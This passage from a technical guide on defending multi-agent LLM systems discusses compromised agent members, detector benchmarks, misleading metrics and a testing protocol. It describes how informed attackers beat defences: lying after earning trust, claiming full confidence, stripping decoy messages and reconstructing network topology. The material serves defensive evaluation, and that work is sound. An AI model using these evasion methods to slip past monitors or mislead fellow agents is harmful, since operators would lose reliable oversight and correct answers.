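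In the version that read activations, all six weaker members started with wrong answers, but the joint answer was right every time. The researchers had picked the ten problems to separate the strong model from the weak one. They had also trained a classifier to recognize correct answers from each model's activations. The company cannot read those activations when another supplier runs the member. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

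Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, retested this approach with attackers that always claimed full confidence. They compared it with a method in which each member solves the problem and itself scores every reply it receives. The member then drops up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring replies, but only those that score below its own answer, and revises its answer using the rest. The network needs enough alternative routes to keep information flowing after these cuts, so a chain would not work.

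On HMMT-25, a set of competition math problems, four members running GPT-5.6-sol worked with three attackers. The honest members' majority answer was correct on 93.3% of problems with the new method and 10% with the older method, which relied on reported confidence. On AIME 2025, another competition set, the majority answer with the older method was wrong on every problem, although individual members had initially answered about 61% of problems correctly.

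The 93.3% is less impressive than it looks. All four honest members were right on every HMMT-25 problem before the discussion, so a plain vote among the seven would have scored 100%. The discussion lowered the score even with the defense. The discussion also takes $n(1+2T)$ model calls for $n$ members and $T$ rounds. With seven members and six rounds, that is 91 calls, compared with seven for a vote. The attackers were also easy to spot because they sent answers to a different question.

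| Experiment | Task | What counts as success | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Agree on an arbitrary number | All honest agents agree in time on an honest starting number | Tried to prevent agreement |
| Anand and Pappas | Agree on an arbitrary number | All honest agents hold the same number at the end | Pushed toward extremes, unaware of the filter |
| Zheng and colleagues | Solve chosen problems | The selected answer is right | Gave weaker answers, without trying to mislead |
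| Lee and colleagues | Solve math and common-sense problems | The honest majority is right | Answered a different question and claimed full confidence |

Much of the conflict comes from the difference between the tasks. A member that solves a math problem correctly can check the answer and keep it, whatever the others say. When the task is only to agree on a number, an agent that starts with 17 has no reason to think it is better than 23. The agent can succeed only by settling on the same number as the others, which gives an attacker many chances to interfere.

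How reliable a group looks also depends on whether success requires every honest member to be right or only a majority. Suppose each of eight honest members independently ends with the right answer 95% of the time. All eight will be right in only 66% of cases, but at least five will be right in more than 99.9%.

None of the four experiments tested a capable attacker that argues for a plausible wrong answer and knows how the defense works. The results of Zheng and colleagues also do not refute the Byzantine bound, which concerns what a group can guarantee against any possible behavior. Their six weaker models were trying to help, which is a much easier case.

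Members can check an answer about the notice period, as they could with a math problem, if they can all read the contract. But if only D can open the archive, the others cannot check its answer, and adding more members without access does not help. Some of the company's other decisions are arbitrary, such as which of several suitable days to send the letter. A program should choose the day, because a discussion would give an attacker a chance to block the decision.

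For questions with a right answer, the company should save each member's reply before discussion. If the vote on those first replies differs from the vote after discussion, either the members corrected a mistake or an attacker persuaded them, so a person should check the contract before accepting either answer.

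## Testing whether a defence works

The company has a detector, a rule for isolating members and a way of combining answers that limits the harm a missed attacker can do. Even if each part works on its own, together they can leave the company worse off, for example if the detector removes the members that the vote depends on. The company therefore has to test the parts together, and it can't rely much on published tests. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) reviewed 22 studies, and only seven reported a concrete evaluation of a defence.

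### What each measure leaves out

Published attack success rates are comparable only if they count the same thing. In the contract example, C and D both answer 30 after round two. The attack success rate is 50% if it counts all four members, as in the G-Safeguard tests. It is 33% if it counts only honest members that started with the right answer, as Abedini and colleagues do. If it counts joint answers, it is 100% when D speaks last and 0% when A does.

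Averages can hide failures. Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard reduced the success rate of tool attacks by an average of 12.67%, but in groups of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, these attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it. Relative figures can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Shi and colleagues report that the average attack success rate was 67.47% lower with SAIGuard than with the strongest alternative, a difference of about 11 percentage points (5.37% compared with 16.51%).

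A low attack success rate also doesn't show what stopped the attacks. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) therefore replaces the single figure with separate rates for refusal, breach, interception and penetration. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in each of two systems. In the first, the model refuses the remaining 90%. In the second, the model obeys every malicious instruction and a filter blocks 90% of the resulting actions. If an update breaks the filter, the second system loses all its protection.

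The other common measures have gaps of their own.

| Measure | What it counts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the joint answer | Questions the system answers correctly | Whether the detector found the right member |
| Recall | Malicious members that the detector flags | How many honest members it also flags |
| Precision | Flagged members that are malicious | Missed attackers, and the effect of how common attackers are |
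| AUROC | How often a malicious member scores above an honest one | Performance at the threshold the company will use |
| Time to detection | Messages or rounds between the first malicious message and the alarm | Attacks that never raise an alarm |
| Honest members removed | Wrongful removals per 100 conversations | What those members knew |
| Cost | Tokens, running time and money | Staff time spent investigating alarms |

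Accuracy and attack success can rank two defences differently. When Shi and colleagues altered messages between members, XG-Guard had a lower attack success rate than BlindGuard (0.46% against 0.78%) but also lower accuracy (87.0% against 88.1%). Both differences are small, but a builder who looked at only one measure would choose XG-Guard on attack success and BlindGuard on accuracy.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss attackers and flag honest members. In tests by Xu and colleagues on common-sense questions, G-Safeguard had an AUROC of 94.3% when members replied in synchronized rounds. At the threshold in use, it caught 82% of attackers and flagged 20% of honest members. When members replied at different times, the AUROC fell to 70.6%. The detector then caught 55% of attackers and flagged 45% of honest members, so an alarm at that threshold was almost no evidence that a member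 was malicious.

An average time to detection leaves out the attacks that a detector misses. If a detector catches half of all attacks after one round and misses the other half, its average time is one round. The company should instead report the share of all attacks, including missed ones, that the detector has caught by the end of each round. It should also record whether the alarm came before another member read the false message.

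### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision depends on how common malicious members are. If $\pi$ is their share, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Laboratory groups usually have three attackers among eight members. A working system might have one attacker in every 100 members, or far fewer. The table shows how the same detector, with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, would perform on 10,000 members in each setting.

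| | 3 in 8 malicious | 1 in 100 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious members | 3,750 | 100 |
| Malicious members flagged | 3,375 | 90 |
| Honest members flagged | about 313 | 495 |
| Precision | 92% | 15% |

The detector is equally good in both columns and would have the same AUROC. But in the second column, 495 of its 585 alarms are false. If each alarm takes a person 15 minutes to investigate, the company spends about 146 hours to find 90 attackers. To reach 90% precision at this base rate without losing recall, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

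Confirming such a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless runs. If a detector raises no false alarms in $n$ independent checks, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of 0.1% or lower therefore takes about 3,000 checks without a false alarm. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* lists TAMAS, a multi-agent security benchmark with 300 adversarial tasks and 100 harmless ones. Including harmless tasks is good practice, but raising no false alarms on 100 of them only rules out rates above about 3%.

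### MAADBench: 25 detectors on natural errors

*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors on the same set of conversations, in which agents solve escape-room puzzles. One agent picks the real clue from among fakes, another solves the math or programming problem in it, and a third uses the result to adjust the reading on an instrument such as a thermometer. In the hardest rooms, a planner must also choose the order of the puzzles, because solving one can lock another.

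The software that builds a room has the correct result of every step, so it can label each step without a person or an LLM judge. The researchers estimate that hand labelling cost about $38 per conversation in an earlier benchmark. The software's labels cost almost nothing, and anyone can generate new rooms and conversations when new models appear.

Ma and colleagues ran 200 rooms with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which produced 5,200 conversations and cost $394. Opus 4.8 solved 48.0% of its rooms and GPT-4.1 solved 17.1%. The detectors then had to find the mistakes in a subset of 17,180 steps, about a fifth of which were wrong.

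| Training | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for every training step | XGBoost | 0.88 |
| Labels for every training step | Random forest | 0.86 |
| Labels for every training step | G-Safeguard | 0.83 |
| 5% of the errors labelled | DeepSAD | 0.80 |
| 5% of the errors labelled | G-Safeguard | 0.80 |
| Normal steps only | DOMINANT | 0.70 |
| Normal steps only | BlindGuard | 0.42 |
| Six examples in the prompt | Gemma 4 models as judges | 0.57–0.63 |
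| None | Gemma 4 models as judges | 0.54–0.60 |

Labels made the largest difference to detection. DeepSAD learns a compact region of normal behavior and pushes known errors out of it. With only a few labels, it did much better than the best detector trained on normal steps alone. The two best detectors, XGBoost and random forest, use decision trees and no graph. XGBoost also beat the graph networks in Zavrak's study of tool calls.

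The supervised methods would probably score lower on a new task. Ma and colleagues split the steps randomly between training and testing, so steps from one conversation can appear in both, and XGBoost's text features cover everything the agents had written up to that step. Splitting by room would be a stricter test, as splitting by task was in Zavrak's data.

The thresholds also used information that a company would not have, because each detector flagged as many steps as there were errors in the test set. Even with that help, XGBoost had an F1 of 0.59, so it missed about four in ten errors and about four in ten of its alarms were false. Detectors with similar AUROCs can also differ in F1. With 5% of the errors labelled, DeepSAD and G-Safeguard had nearly the same AUROC, but their F1 scores were 0.49 and 0.32.

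When several steps in a puzzle went wrong, the detectors caught an average of 29% of the first errors and 47% of those in the middle. G-Safeguard with full labels caught 17% of the first errors and 64% of the middle ones. Missing the first error is bad for a defender because it is the one the other agents inherit. However, the detectors also caught an average of only 29% of the last errors in a chain. Within each group of detectors, being first in a chain lowered recall by at most about four points compared with the same kinds of error elsewhere, so most of the difference seems to come from what kind of step tends to fail first.

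Results also varied with the model that wrote the conversation. For the largest Gemma judge, given six examples, the AUROC differed by nearly 0.38 between the models whose conversations were easiest and hardest to judge. That judge also took 6.2 hours on an A100 GPU, while each conventional detector took 3 to 26 minutes on a smaller GPU.

None of these conversations contains an attacker. An agent that converts a temperature wrongly does not argue for its result, wait for a valuable question or arrange for another agent to agree. XGBoost's score of 0.88 therefore doesn't estimate how often it would catch D. BlindGuard's 0.42 doesn't show that it fails against attackers either, since it ranked them well above chance in its own tests. It may have scored low here because it has difficulty with specialists, and the escape-room agents have different jobs.

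The findings on the value of labels, the strength of simple detectors and the variation between models are more likely to carry over to attacks, although each needs checking. Nobody in the conversations is malicious, so every time an attack detector flags a member, the accusation is false. The company could therefore also run its detector on them to see how often honest mistakes set it off, although Ma and colleagues did not design them for this.

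### CatchBench and GAMMAF

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a detector can find out before, during and after a run. Before the run, the detector is given only the agents' declared tools and tasks. During the run, it is given the log so far, and afterward the full log. The benchmark has 1,187 configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. Its main tests during and after a run concern ordinary failures, not attacks.

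Failed runs tended to be shorter in a collection of software repair tasks, so a run's size helped predict failure. After a quarter of the run, size alone reached an AUROC of 0.794 when Zhao and colleagues allowed its relationship with failure to be curved, and adding the links between steps brought no clear improvement. A detector that used the links had an AUROC of 0.742, and seemed to give early warning only when compared with a simpler model of size and event counts, which had 0.629. The quarter mark also can't be identified during a run, because nobody knows yet how long the run will be. On customer-service tasks, no detector reached 0.70 even with the complete log.

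Graph methods had no clear advantage over simpler ones here either. On the finished software runs, an adapted G-Safeguard averaged 0.824 and a linear model with hand-built features averaged 0.819. An adapted GUARDIAN scored 0.767, compared with 0.765 for ECOD, a standard outlier detector that uses no graph. The adaptations leave out parts of the original methods, and these logs are not debates among several members. These results are still a good reason to check what a graph detector adds before using one.

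One task in CatchBench is to find tools that an agent has but doesn't need. In one of the six sources of configurations, the needed tool always came first in the list, so a rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest found all 510 unneeded tools with no false alarms, without using the tools' names. The company could make the same mistake by always putting its test attacker at the end of the chain. It should shuffle the members' names, positions and speaking order, then check whether a rule based on these alone can find the attacker.

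A strong language model reading the logs cannot yet replace a detector. In 126 failed runs, GPT-5.5 identified the decisive wrong step 45.2% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so 45–50% of the time, compared with 11.9% for random guessing.

*GAMMAF* (Mateo-Torrejón and Sánchez-Macián, 2026), a framework for comparing graph-based monitors, is closer to the company's problem because it injects adversarial members into the system. The company can measure recall with planted attackers, and false alarms with ordinary mistakes such as those in MAADBench. But planted attackers behave only as their designer imagined, so the test also needs someone who is trying to beat the defence.

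### Attackers who know the defense

Most defences in this field are public, often with their code, so an attacker may know what a detector measures. A fair test should assume that it does. The table lists the most demanding attackers in several published tests.

| Defense | Attacker | Designed to beat this defense? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust scores, in the tests by Abedini and colleagues | Answered correctly during the warm-up, then lied | Yes, and it defeated scores that no longer changed |
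| Confidence weighting, retested by Lee and colleagues | Always claimed full confidence | Yes, and accuracy collapsed |
| *Illusion*, which hides the topology | Removed suspicious messages before analyzing the rest | Yes, but with only two simple filters |
| MiniRep | Earned trust first | Partly, because MiniRep also checks each new answer |
| The required voting lead of Xu, Ounis and colleagues | Read the honest replies before answering | Partly |
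| The numerical filter of Anand and Pappas | Pushed toward extreme values | No |
| OpenEvoShield | Switched to new kinds of attack | No |
| G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and SAIGuard | Used fixed sets of attacks | No, in their main tests |

Two of the simpler defences did badly against attackers who knew about them. The main tests of the graph detectors don't show how well they withstand such attackers. Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on attacks it had not trained on, but an attack can be new to a detector even if the attacker knows nothing about it. An informed attacker is harder to withstand because it can look for behaviour that the detector treats as normal.

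Attackers can also try more than once. If a detector stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 20 tries has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. AgentLAB, another benchmark that *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* lists, includes 644 cases of attacks that adapt over many steps. These attacks target single agents, so a company whose system has several agents would have to build an equivalent benchmark itself.

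### Whether the topology can stay secret

An attacker who knows which member is the hub can do more damage than one who picks a member at random, so a defender might try to keep the topology secret. In *Illusion*, Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works, assuming that the attacker had obtained the messages, in order, but did not know who could write to whom.

Without a defence, the best method reconstructed the connections with an F1 above 0.87, where 1 means finding every real connection and inventing none. GPT-5.4, given the same messages, scored above 0.62. The messages contain evidence of the connections because a member that reads another's reply tends to build on it.

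*Illusion* adds false connections. Members write extra messages to members they would not normally contact, and the system keeps only the connections that barely change the receiver's behavior. The standard setting of three false connections lowered the F1 of the best reconstruction method to 0.62 and that of GPT-5.4 to below 0.38. Cheung and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the false messages and tried to remove them before reconstruction. The best method's F1 fell further, to about 0.5, because the attacker also removed many real messages.

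The false messages did little harm to the system's answers. In all 18 combinations of model, topology and dataset, the change in the final replies stayed within a margin chosen in advance. Accuracy was also stable, except in star networks answering difficult science questions, where it fell by about two points and the test could not rule out a loss of more than five. Three false connections added around 1,000 tokens, and three more added roughly another 1,000 for a smaller benefit.

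A map of the connections with an F1 of 0.62 is still useful to the attacker. The score measures accuracy across connections, not whether the attacker can find the hub, which may be all it needs. The informed attacker also used only two filters, one based on similarity to the task and one on an LLM's judgment. A filter trained on examples of false messages might do better.

Hiding the topology helps even less when a member is compromised. An attacker who controls D can see which members write to it and which it can answer. A false connection from D to A would also give D a direct route to A that the real chain lacks. The published tests of whether false connections are harmless did not include a malicious member. The company can use false connections to slow down an outsider, but it should test its defense against an attacker who has the correct graph.

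### A protocol for the company

The company should settle on the detector, its threshold and the conditions for passing before it looks at any test results. It should then run the same questions with and without the defence.

| Run | What changes | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No attacker | Honest members removed, joint accuracy and cost |
| Familiar attacks | Attacks like those used in training | Recall and joint accuracy, as a best case |
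| Unseen attacks | One kind of attack left out of training at a time | The same, for the worst kind as well as the average |
| Unseen models | A member's model replaced by one from another supplier | The same, without a new threshold |
| Unseen topologies and timing | Other connections, other positions for the attacker, and members that reply at different times | The same, for each arrangement |
| Informed attacker | Someone who knows the detector and can revise the attack | Success after 1, 5 and 20 attempts |

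For the clean run, 250 conversations with four members and three rounds would give 3,000 checks. False alarms tend to repeat within a conversation, so counting conversations is safer than counting checks. If none of the 250 contains a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% of clean conversations. The set should include honest members that disagree with the majority, make mistakes or argue forcefully, since these are the members the detectors most often mistake for attackers.

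In the runs with unseen attacks, the defense must not receive hints about them. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the security of multi-agent systems, includes a defense that adds a warning to each agent's prompt. The standard warning names the type of attack in the experiment, such as a compromised agent. *ORBIT* also includes a general warning that leaves this out, and only that version resembles what the company could write before an attack.

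A defence needs a separate test on each new topology because its performance may not improve or worsen steadily as connections increase. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* rebuilt G-Safeguard for a recommendation system in which user agents connect to item agents. The safety benefit for user agents rose and fell as connectivity changed, so results from one sparse and one dense network would not have predicted the benefit at intermediate connectivity.

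In each run, the company should also compare the detector with simpler methods: XGBoost trained on the text of the messages without the graph, a rule that uses only message length, and random removal of as many members as the detector removes. Removing any member can lower the attack success rate, so if the detector does no better than random removal, the benefit comes from having fewer members rather than from detecting malicious ones.

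For the last run, the company should give a tester the detector's description and the correct topology, and say after each attempt whether the detector raised an alarm. A fixed limit on attempts makes results comparable between versions. The tester should work in a copy of the system with no access to real files or outside contacts. The company should also keep some successful attacks out of later training so that it can test the next version on them.

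A defence's overall benefit also depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the defence raises accuracy under attack from 65% to 78% but lowers it in clean conversations from 80% to 79%. If one question in 100 comes under attack, then among 10,000 questions the defence corrects 13 answers and spoils 99. About 7% of questions would have to come under attack for the gains to equal the losses. At one in 100, the company should switch the defence on only if a wrong answer planted by an attacker does at least 7.6 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That may well be true for a termination letter, but is less likely for a routine question about payment terms.
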